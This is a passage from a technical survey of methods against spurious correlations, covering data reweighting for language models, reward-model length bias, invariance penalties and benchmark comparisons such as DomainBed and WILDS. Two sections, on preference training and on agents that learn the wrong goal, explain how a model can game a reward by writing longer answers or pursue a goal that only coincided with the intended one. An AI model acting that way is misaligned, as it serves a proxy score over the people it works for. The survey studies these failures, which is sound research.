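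The two studies differ in model size, number of domains and baseline, and the baseline may matter most. Xie and colleagues compared their mixture for The Pile with the default mixture, which The Pile's creators had chosen by rule of thumb. They also tested a collection with eight domains, using equal amounts of each domain as the baseline. The first round of DoReMi on this collection gave about the same task accuracy as the baseline, and it took a second round to match weights tuned on the tasks themselves. Some of the gain on The Pile may therefore reflect a poor default mixture.

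Later papers disagree on whether higher loss should mean more weight or less. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) makes a domain's weight proportional to one over the square root of its loss, so a domain with a quarter of another's loss counts twice as much per token. In a test with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, this rule did about as well as a good fixed ratio, without a separate search for that ratio. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives more weight to groups with higher loss, as group DRO does, but adds a penalty that limits how far the weights can move. It tests the rule on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and describes the experiment as preliminary.

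These studies measure perplexity and task accuracy but do not test whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Changing the domain weights may do little to reduce such reliance. If a misleading cue predicts the next token in every domain, reweighting the domains will not remove it, just as reweighting the two training environments did not help in the two-bit example.

### Weights for individual texts

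Sow and colleagues give each text its own weight, based on its current loss. Their most successful rule, LinUpper, works as follows for each batch:

1. Rescale the losses linearly so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is +1. Call the result h.
2. Calculate s = min(h + 1, 1).
3. Weight each text in proportion to exp(s/r), where r is a constant that decreases during training.

Every text in the upper half of the range has 2.7 times the weight of the easiest text when r = 1, and 7.4 times when r = 0.5. The cap in step 2 prevents the hardest texts, which may be corrupted, from dominating training as they could in robust optimisation. The rule needs no extra passes through the model because training already calculates the losses.

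Sow and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 175 billion tokens. The reweighting method LinUpper raised its average accuracy over 19 tasks from 49.8% to 51.1%, with gains on 14 of them. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, LinUpper raised the average from 46.6% to 47.6%. On four reasoning tasks, a smaller model reached 40.9% with LinUpper alone, compared with 39.4% with equal weights, 41.0% with DoReMi and 41.5% with LinUpper and DoReMi combined.

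The rule moves some of the model's capacity from easy text to hard text. In the smaller model, the loss fell from 4.27 to 4.20 on C4, a collection of web pages, but rose from 1.66 to 1.72 on code from GitHub, the most predictable domain. Two alternative rules, one favouring text with medium losses and the other favouring text with very low or very high losses, gave a higher average loss than equal weights.

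Sow and colleagues also prove that giving less weight to low-loss examples can make the average loss fall faster during training, assuming convex losses and a model that can fit every example perfectly. This result has no bearing on which features the model uses.

The two-bit example shows why weights based on the current loss may not remove a spurious feature. The bits disagree and X2 is right in 21.25% of the pooled training data, while they disagree and X1 is right in 11.25%. If the model outputs zero when the bits disagree, both kinds of example have the same loss and hence the same weight, so the more common kind pulls the prediction towards X2. A model that starts by following X2 and trains in small steps can therefore never cross zero to follow X1, whatever function of the loss determines the weights.

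LinUpper with r = 1, for instance, settles at an output of 0.72 when both bits are +1 and −0.13 when only X1 is +1. The second output was −0.31 under ERM, so the model relies less on X2, but its worst-group accuracy is still zero. JTT avoids this problem by fixing its error set before it trains the final model.

Weights can also depend on what a text contains. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* introduces ADAPT, which adjusts the weights throughout training instead of filtering the data beforehand, because filtering can discard useful variety. According to *DataFlex* (2026), ADAPT compares a numerical representation of each text with those of a validation set. Its developers treat data selection and domain mixing as special cases of reweighting. In selection, each weight is 0 or 1, and in domain mixing, texts in the same domain share a weight.

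A validation set could in principle provide information about spurious features, as trusted data do for classifiers, but only if someone chose it with those features in mind. Sow and colleagues also argue that a small held-out set is a poor guide for a general-purpose language model.

### Human preferences as labels

A *reward model* gives each answer to a prompt a score r. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one, usually with the loss

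−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, its loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Raters may favour answers that are longer, have more headings or agree with the user, even when told to judge something else. The loss does not distinguish these properties from the ones raters were supposed to judge.

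To apply the two-bit example to this problem, let X1 indicate which of two answers is more correct, X2 which is longer, and Y which one the rater chose. At the pooled error rates, raters choose the more correct answer 75% of the time and the longer one 85% of the time. Logistic regression again gives coefficients of 1.10 for correctness and 1.73 for length, so a longer but less correct answer scores higher than a shorter, more correct one.

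The mistake matters more in a reward model than in a classifier, because developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can raise its score by writing more, whether or not the extra text is correct. This training creates a new environment in which length may no longer predict quality.

**Balancing the pairs** is the simplest remedy. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses both the label and the length difference, so the usual four groups reduce to two: pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. A program can count the words, so nobody has to label these groups by hand. For agreement with the user, someone would first have to work out what the user believes. In the example, balancing reduces the coefficient on length to zero and leaves the one on correctness unchanged.

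Balancing can also create a bias. Suppose that the more correct answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, and that raters ignore length and choose the more correct answer 75% of the time. The chosen answer is then longer in 60% of pairs. Ordinary training gives length a coefficient of zero, because correctness explains the whole association between length and the raters' choices. Balancing gives a weight of 0.83 to pairs where the chosen answer is longer and 1.25 to pairs where it is shorter. This changes the coefficient to −0.41, so the reward model penalises longer answers even though the raters ignored length.

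Either kind of rater could produce the same data on length and choice, so one has to look at quality as well. One test is to show raters pairs of equally correct answers that differ in length. Raters with a length bias would favour the longer answer, while the unbiased raters in the second example would be indifferent.

An invariance penalty needs environments that differ in how much length influences the raters' choices, such as groups of raters who received different instructions. IRMv1 can be used as before, except that the multiplier w scales the score differences. If one group of raters chooses the longer answer 90% of the time and another 80%, the gradients with respect to w for the ordinary reward model are −0.058 and +0.058. A reward model based on correctness alone has the lower objective only when the penalty weight exceeds about 62, compared with 87 for squared loss.

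IRMv1 does not help when all the raters have the same habits. Balancing would still work, but only for features someone has thought to measure.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning takes a series of actions and receives rewards, with no labels for the correct action. A spurious correlation in training can teach it an unintended goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

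Suppose an agent plays a platform game and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end of the level. Running to the right and looking for the coin earn the same reward in every level. No weighting of these levels can separate the two goals, because the minority group, levels with the coin somewhere else, is empty.

Now suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of the levels, and an agent that always runs to the right misses it there. Its average reward is still 0.99, so learning the intended goal would add only 0.01. The rare levels have much more influence if training weights levels by *regret*, which here is the highest achievable reward on a level minus the agent's reward. The agent's regret is 1 on the rare levels and 0 on the others. If group DRO's update uses regret in place of loss, with a step size of 1, the rare levels' share of the training weight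 rises from 1% to 60% after five updates, provided the agent does not change.

An agent that looks for the coin has no regret on any level, so it minimises the worst-case regret. As with noisy groups, regret excludes what no model can improve, so impossible levels have no regret and get no extra weight.

Regret-based weighting cannot help if the available levels never separate the two goals, or if the reward in the rare levels is wrong. Regret is also difficult to measure, because the highest achievable reward is usually unknown. The agent's best result so far on a level can serve as an estimate of that reward. But an agent that has always run to the right has never found a coin elsewhere, so this estimate would give the rare levels zero regret, although their true regret is the highest. A second agent that explores differently could give a better estimate if it sometimes reached the coin.

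### Matching gradients across versions of a problem

Language models can also learn to rely on the surface features of a problem to solve it. A model might handle a calculation about dollars but fail on the same calculation about doses of medicine. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, try to prevent this when a small student model learns from a larger teacher model's worked solutions.

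They create the environments themselves. The teacher, GPT-4.5, extracts the logical structure of a problem and writes four versions of it, in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After discarding sets whose versions did not match closely enough, the researchers had 39,000 sets of four. For each set, training proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the student's loss separately for each of the four versions.
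2. For each parameter d, calculate the mean ḡ_d and the variance V_d of the four gradients.
3. Multiply the mean gradient by exp(−τV_d), with τ = 0.5, and use the result to update the student.

The method assumes that a parameter involved in the reasoning should need the same change in every version, while the change to one that responds to the subject matter should vary. It trains only a small set of added parameters, but calculates the variances for the full weight matrices they modify and then compresses the result to fit the added parameters.

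The student model was LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023. The table gives accuracy on ARB, a set of graduate-level questions, after training that excluded ARB's law and biology questions. The last three rows show variants of the new method.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 |
| IRM | 69.1 |
| V-REx | 69.8 |
| Best competing gradient method | 73.2 |
| Invariant gradient alignment | 79.4 |
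| Same four versions, no mask | 75.1 |
| Mask, but unrelated problems grouped together | 73.6 |
| One subject only | 65.8 |

The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 14.3 points, but most of it comes from the data, since averaging the gradients of the four versions without the mask gave 75.1% and the mask added only 4.3 points. Applying the mask to unrelated problems did worse than using no mask, which suggests that the careful matching matters.

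The baselines are also inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning used all four versions, which should make it almost the same as the variant without the mask. But the two differ by ten points, and ordinary fine-tuning scores close to the result for a single subject. If 75.1% is the right baseline, IRM and V-REx did worse than ordinary training on the same data. The withheld subjects were also not entirely new, because the training sets included legal and medical problems.

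When Cheng and colleagues let versions of the same original problem appear in both training and test data, accuracy on ARB, an outside benchmark, jumped to 89.2%. They rightly present this as a warning about leakage, but it is hard to see how leakage could raise the ARB score unless the original problems included ARB questions or close variants of them.

The mask also has a theoretical weakness. Cheng and colleagues prove that it never reaches zero, which they count as an advantage because no parameter stops learning altogether. But this also means the masked gradient is zero exactly where the ordinary average gradient is zero, so the mask can change the path of training without removing any point where ordinary training could stop.

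The two-bit example with a linear predictor has only one such place, the ERM solution. At the start of training, with both coefficients at zero, the gradients for X2 are −0.8 and −0.6 in the two environments, so their variance is 0.01. With τ = 0.5, the mask multiplies the update for X2 by 0.995, which has almost no effect. With τ = 500, it multiplies the update by 0.007, and the predictor first comes close to 0.5 × X1, then slowly drifts to the ERM solution. A large network has many possible solutions, so the path training takes may matter more, but the method's result would still depend on when training stops.

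The mask also depends on the scale of the gradients. At τ = 0.5, the variance must be about 1.4 to halve an update. Without rescaling, the gradients for individual parameters of a large network are usually far too small to reach that variance.

### Looking for what is invariant across contexts

Invariance could also be used to test a language model's claims. In "Against All Likelihood", Lopez-Paz describes a training corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" many times. Training for likelihood makes the model more likely to repeat the error, which is the correct result under that objective. A person would instead check whether encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers all agreed. Lopez-Paz proposes looking for statements that hold across such sources, even if they are not the most probable in any one of them.

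Lopez-Paz does not propose a new penalty for pretraining. The suggested procedure mostly takes place after training:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives.
3. Ask it what is the same in all the answers, and use that as the final answer. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.
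4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the question and the final answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's. An existing method, self-consistency, takes a majority vote over repeated answers to the same question. Changing the context could also reveal answers that depend on the question's wording.

Lopez-Paz argues that this might succeed where IRM had limited success, because a written answer contains more information than a label. The label "waterbird" does not show whether the classifier relied on the bird or the water. A language model might write that it cannot identify the bird but can see water behind it. The written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that it may not.

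The choice of contexts is as important here as the choice of environments for IRM. The common part of the answers may be too vague to be useful if there are too many perspectives, and may include errors if there are too few. The article reports no experiments showing how often either happens.

A more basic problem is that all the contexts come from one model. If the wrong answer "Berlin" appears throughout the corpus, the model may give it from every perspective, and step 4 would then reinforce the error. Lopez-Paz accepts this limit and suggests also using other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments, which are less likely to share its mistakes.

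## Controlled comparisons with ordinary training

The methods' own developers reported most of the gains so far, and they also chose the baselines and the range of settings. Better tuning of ERM has removed much of group DRO's apparent advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA. Several larger studies therefore gave many methods the same networks, data and tuning budget.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for *domain generalisation*, the task of training on several environments and predicting in a new one. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM and a version of group DRO that treats each environment as a group. Two of the others, CORAL and MMD, learn features with similar distributions in every environment.

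The suite contains seven image datasets. Each environment in turn served as the test environment, and the networks trained on the rest. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They then chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

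- **Training environments:** highest accuracy on held-out data from all the training environments.
- **Leave one out:** highest average accuracy when each training environment in turn is left out of training and used for validation.
- **Oracle:** highest accuracy on validation data from the test environment, with one look per combination and no early stopping.

The last rule requires data that a real user would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five of the nine methods.

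| Method | Colored MNIST, training environments | Leave one out | Oracle | All seven datasets, training environments | Leave one out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

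No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also outperformed the best previously published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these gains to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some competing methods might improve on ERM if they used the same techniques.

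The averages combine two kinds of dataset. Colored MNIST is built around an unstable correlation, as the relation between colour and label changes from one environment to another. In the other six, mainly the images themselves change, for example from photographs to cartoons. When settings were chosen using data from the test environment (oracle selection), IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST but was 1.8 points worse on average on the other six. Without oracle selection, IRM did not help on Colored MNIST either.

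### How the selection rule affects the result

The two-bit example explains the 52% on Colored MNIST. DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn for testing. Their colour error rates are 10%, 20% and 90%. If the 90% environment is held out, ERM relies on colour and is right 10% of the time. If either of the others is held out, the two training environments have nearly opposite correlations, so ERM relies on the digit's shape and is right 75% of the time. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53%, close to the measured 52%.

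To do better, a user has to choose a model that follows the stable bit X1 instead of one that follows the spurious bit X2. The next table gives both models' validation scores under different selection rules when X2 is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the training environments.

| Selection rule | Model following X1 (%) | Model following X2 (%) | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75 | 85 | X2 |
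| Accuracy in the worst training environment | 75 | 80 | X2 |
| Accuracy on the worst label | 75 | 85 | X2 |
| Accuracy on the worst label-by-feature group | 75 | 0 | X1 |
| Accuracy in the reversed environment | 75 | 10 | X1 |

Even if an invariance penalty works perfectly, selecting models by average accuracy then discards the one it produced. The difference shows up only on validation data where X2 fails to predict the label, and collecting such data requires group labels or examples from the new environment.

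Leave-one-out selection fails on Colored MNIST for another reason. Only one environment remains for training after one is reserved for testing and another for validation, so the unstable feature cannot be identified from the training data. Selection could work better with more environments, but it would still favour a spurious feature that is reliable in all of them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete, and that its developers should supply one. Any such rule also relies on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the training environments, and the training data cannot confirm that assumption.

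### A stronger form of ordinary training

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved the baseline further on five of the DomainBed datasets. Their objective is still the average loss, but they changed the training procedure around it:

1. They chose the length of training by validation accuracy instead of stopping at a fixed limit.
2. They then retrained on all the data, including the part previously used for validation.
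3. They started from a better pretrained network.
4. They trained the new last layer alone at first, so that large early updates would not damage the pretrained features.
5. They averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

For ResNet-50, they also let the batch-normalisation statistics change during training. The validation data came only from the training environments. The next table includes MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained network, and SWAD, another way of averaging weights.

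| ResNet-50 training method | Average accuracy over five datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 |
| ERM with CORAL | 64.5 |
| ERM with MIRO and SWAD | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ without weight averaging | 65.9 |
| ERM++ without the better starting network | 67.6 |
| ERM++ without retraining on all data | 67.7 |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 69.4 |

Weight averaging mattered most in ERM++, and it needs no environment labels. Without the better starting network, ERM++ falls half a point behind the best earlier combination instead of leading it. Adding MIRO still gave a small gain, so a specialised method can improve on a stronger baseline. However, comparing a method with a weakly trained ERM network can greatly exaggerate its benefit.

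### Changes in the proportions of groups

DomainBed tests methods in new environments. Other benchmarks also test *subpopulation shift*, a change in how common each group is. WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, covers both kinds of change and includes satellite images and tissue samples from different hospitals. According to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the original WILDS evaluation compared only four methods on five datasets.

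Yang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. To describe what changes in each dataset, they divide an input x into stable features x_core and other attributes a, and write the probability of a label y as

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

The three factors are the evidence from the stable features, the evidence from the attributes and the frequency of the label. In the pooled two-bit data, when both bits are +1, the probability of a positive label is 1.5 × 1.26 × 0.5, or about 0.944. Balancing the groups changes the attribute factor to 1, which leaves 0.75, the prediction from X1 alone.

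The formula leads to four basic types of shift, which often occur together:

- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some values of an attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- *Class imbalance*: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- *Attribute generalisation*: the test data contain attribute values that are absent from training.

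By this classification, only four of the 12 datasets contain a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and a set of chest X-rays from several sites. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance, which makes it weak evidence about spurious correlations. Idrissi and colleagues had similarly suspected that negation words affect only a small share of its examples. Across all 12 datasets, existing methods improved robustness to some types of shift but not others.

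Yang and colleagues also found that selecting models by their accuracy on the label they predict least accurately worked surprisingly well without group labels. This rule can help when the difficult group has the rare label. In CelebA, for example, blond people are the smaller class and blond men are the worst group. The rule would not help in the two-bit example, where both labels are equally common and a model that follows X2 is 85% accurate on each.

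Their results also show a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 60 of them and raises a false alarm for 1% of the healthy patients, while another detects 90 and raises a false alarm for 10%. If the sick and the healthy are the two groups, the second model has a worst-group accuracy of 90%, compared with 60% for the first. But its precision is only 8%, compared with 38% for the first, because it raises 990 false alarms instead of 99.

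### Too few minority examples to choose a model

Worst-group selection is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate for the smallest group. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 80%, this is 12.6 percentage points with 10 examples and 4.0 with 100. With 10 examples, a model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%.

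Taking the minimum over groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If a model is 80% accurate on each of four groups, with 10 validation examples per group, its lowest measured group accuracy will average about 67%. With 100 examples per group, it will average about 76%. A user who compares dozens of settings also tends to select one whose score is high partly by chance.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender built datasets with only 800 training and 200 validation images, in which some groups had just eight training and two validation images each. They made two versions for each of four kinds of images. In one version, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the other, only one class had a rare group. A naturally skewed set of ovarian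 follicle images brought the number of tests to nine.

The starting networks were small. They were trained by ERM from random weights and chosen by average validation accuracy. On one synthetic dataset, the chosen network scored 97.5% on the validation data, but its accuracy on the test data averaged 51.1% across the four groups and was 1.8% on the worst group.

Delzer and Bender tried to correct each network with deep feature reweighting (DFR), group DRO and three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions:

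- P-ClArC estimates the direction in feature space that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it from the network's representation.
- RR-ClArC finetunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes images until the network's prediction flips. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the new image joins the training set with its original label.

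The next table averages the published results over the nine tests, except in the last column. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group | Follicles, average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 79.8 |
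| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 83.9 |

The explanation-based methods did best on average, but the test conditions did not suit every method equally well. DFR normally refits the last layer on held-out data. Here it used only 32 images, which the network had already been trained on and, in most of the tests, already classified perfectly. On the follicle images, where the smallest group had 93 training examples, DFR did almost as well as CFKD. Group DRO also started from the biased network instead of training a new one.

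CFKD had the advantage of a teacher trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Even so, in one of the two tests on tissue images, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Two validation images per minority group were too few to choose settings reliably. If there are two such groups, a model that only guesses on them has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four images correctly. If a search includes 50 such models and their results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets a perfect minority score. A model that is 80% accurate on these groups would get a perfect score only 41% of the time.

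The experiments had the same problem with model selection. On one version of CelebA, P-ClArC had the highest test accuracy when it removed the spurious direction at the network's sixth layer. Validation accuracy was highest at the first layer, so Delzer and Bender selected a model with lower test accuracy. On the follicle images, P-ClArC reached 78.3% with imperfect group labels but only 76.6% with the true ones, and the difference probably reflects noise in the selection.

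The imperfect labels came from SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction. SpRAy gave accurate labels when the spurious feature was background brightness, but no usable labels when the feature was gender. In another dataset, only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group had the correct label for the spurious feature. Automatic grouping is therefore unlikely to replace human labels when the rare groups are this small.

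### Text from different sources

Tan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for text classifiers. Their three main tasks were finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting deaths from hospital notes, and detecting hate speech. Each task used texts from two sources. During training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the researchers reversed this relation to test robustness. They kept the overall proportions of labels and sources equal, so only the link between them changed.

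For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and ran it with five random seeds. LISA mixes pairs of examples selected to weaken the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent after the reversal.

| Method | Drug abuse | Hospital deaths | Hate speech | Average |
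|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
| Just Train Twice | 87 | 38 | 49 | 58 |
| DFR | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 |
| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

Upsampling and downsampling, the two simplest ways of balancing the data, had the highest averages. Most individual results had a standard deviation of 2 to 6 points across seeds, so IRM's two-point lead over ERM is not reliable. Balancing produced larger gains, of 7 to 10 points, on the hospital and hate speech data. Upsampling and downsampling also did best on three other datasets in which sex, race or text genre replaced the source, although LISA did about as well as downsampling there.

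Stopping ERM at a better time did not help, because even at its best checkpoint for the reversed data, it was much less accurate on that data than on data like the training set. Accuracy on the familiar data did not predict which of the five runs would do best after the reversal. The strength of the source-label correlation at test time predicted accuracy much better, and a linear fit explained 86% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on each of the three tasks. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a classifier on data with a range of correlations before deployment.

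In these results, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the correlation changed. This is puzzling if the groups combine label and source, because changing only their proportions should leave the accuracy within each group unchanged. The measure may therefore use broader groups, such as whole sources. If so, selecting models by worst-group accuracy could still favor those that use the source, as worst-environment selection does in the two-bit example.

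### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

ERM's good results may partly reflect the choice of datasets. Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on new data. When this holds, minimising the training loss is a sensible way to prepare for a new environment, and a method that gives up training accuracy for invariance is likely to do worse than ERM. In the two-bit example, by contrast, following X2 gives higher accuracy in training but lower accuracy after the reversal. Researchers can't test whether a method protects against such a reversal on a dataset that doesn't contain one.

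The DomainBed results are still relevant, because ERM is a good default if most practical shifts resemble a change of image style. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easier to collect some labelled cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as better tests.

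Benchmarks designed for spurious correlations also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the results that Yang and colleagues had published for different datasets. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Across methods, accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with accuracy on NICO++ and had only a mild positive correlation with accuracy on CelebA. Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement within WILDS.

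They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar problems should rank methods similarly. To measure similarity, they calculate

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model)],

where both probabilities are for test data. A high K means that a model trained with equal group weights predicts the worst group's labels much better than ERM does, so the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. In the two-bit example, the logarithm of this ratio averages 0.96 per minority example. If ERM already ignored the spurious feature, it would be close to zero.

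In the next table, the second and third columns of figures are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others declines as their K values differ more, and higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
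| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a test of object recognition with altered backgrounds, fails all three requirements because ERM does about equally well on every group. MultiNLI has a difficult group, and the methods perform differently on it, but its agreement with other benchmarks is unrelated to K. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that a spurious correlation is not its main problem. Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for a new dataset and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K.

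This recipe warrants caution because K requires group labels and is less reliable when they contain errors. K also defines difficulty by how much one remedy, reweighting, improves on ERM, although Bell and colleagues obtained almost the same results with group DRO. Waterbirds' high convergent validity score may be partly due to Citybirds, a near copy with city and country backgrounds that Bell and colleagues added to the comparison. The two datasets have the same K and the same score.

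The best method can also differ between studies of the same benchmark. On Waterbirds, DFR led in Yang and colleagues' results, but LISA led in Bell and colleagues' own runs, with 87.0%. Small differences in rank on a single dataset are therefore a poor reason to prefer one method.

### Larger pretrained networks

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of training method. Teterwak and colleagues used the ERM++ procedure to fine-tune several pretrained networks on the five DomainBed datasets. For ResNet-50, average accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 68.4% depending on the starting weights. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of these results, since the weights that gave the lowest average scored 80.4% on ImageNet and those that gave the highest scored 79.0%.

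The differences were larger for ViT-B, an image transformer. Its average accuracy was 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining, 76.9% with CLIP and 78.6% with DINOv2. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and DINOv2 from 142 million images without labels. The 13-point gap between ImageNet pretraining and DINOv2 is much larger than any difference between the methods in DomainBed.

Models with better pretraining still needed careful fine-tuning. Plain ERM with ViT-B averaged 61.1%, less than ERM with the older ResNet-50. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM with ViT-B reached 83.4%, while CLIP without fine-tuning reached 96.1%. Fine-tuning on a few environments can therefore damage features that already work in a new environment. Several parts of ERM++ address this problem.

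Large pretraining collections may also contain images from the supposedly new environment. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 test images from each dataset and searched for near-identical copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that stands in for such pretraining data. FMoW (satellite images) and PCAM (tissue samples) are the WILDS versions. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Copies found (%) | CLIP without fine-tuning | ERM++ with ResNet-50 | ERM++ with DINOv2 |
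|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 8 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 86.7 |
| PACS | 9 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 96.8 |
| DomainNet | 7.5 | 57.7 | 50.8 | 59.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 0 | 23.1 | 51.2 | 67.4 |
| FMoW | 0 | 19.7 | 48.1 | 54.8 |
| PCAM | 0 | 55.3 | 89.4 | 95.9 |

Without fine-tuning, CLIP did well on the three datasets with copies and poorly on the other three in the table. The term "new environment" may therefore be misleading for the first three. But copies cannot explain all of the benefit of pretraining, because DINOv2 gained 16 points over ResNet-50 on the wildlife pictures in Terra Incognita and over six points on both WILDS datasets.

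Higher accuracy in new environments does not show that a network ignores spurious features. Showing this requires a test in which those features conflict with the label. The five datasets used for ERM++ do not include Colored MNIST, the only DomainBed dataset built around such a conflict.
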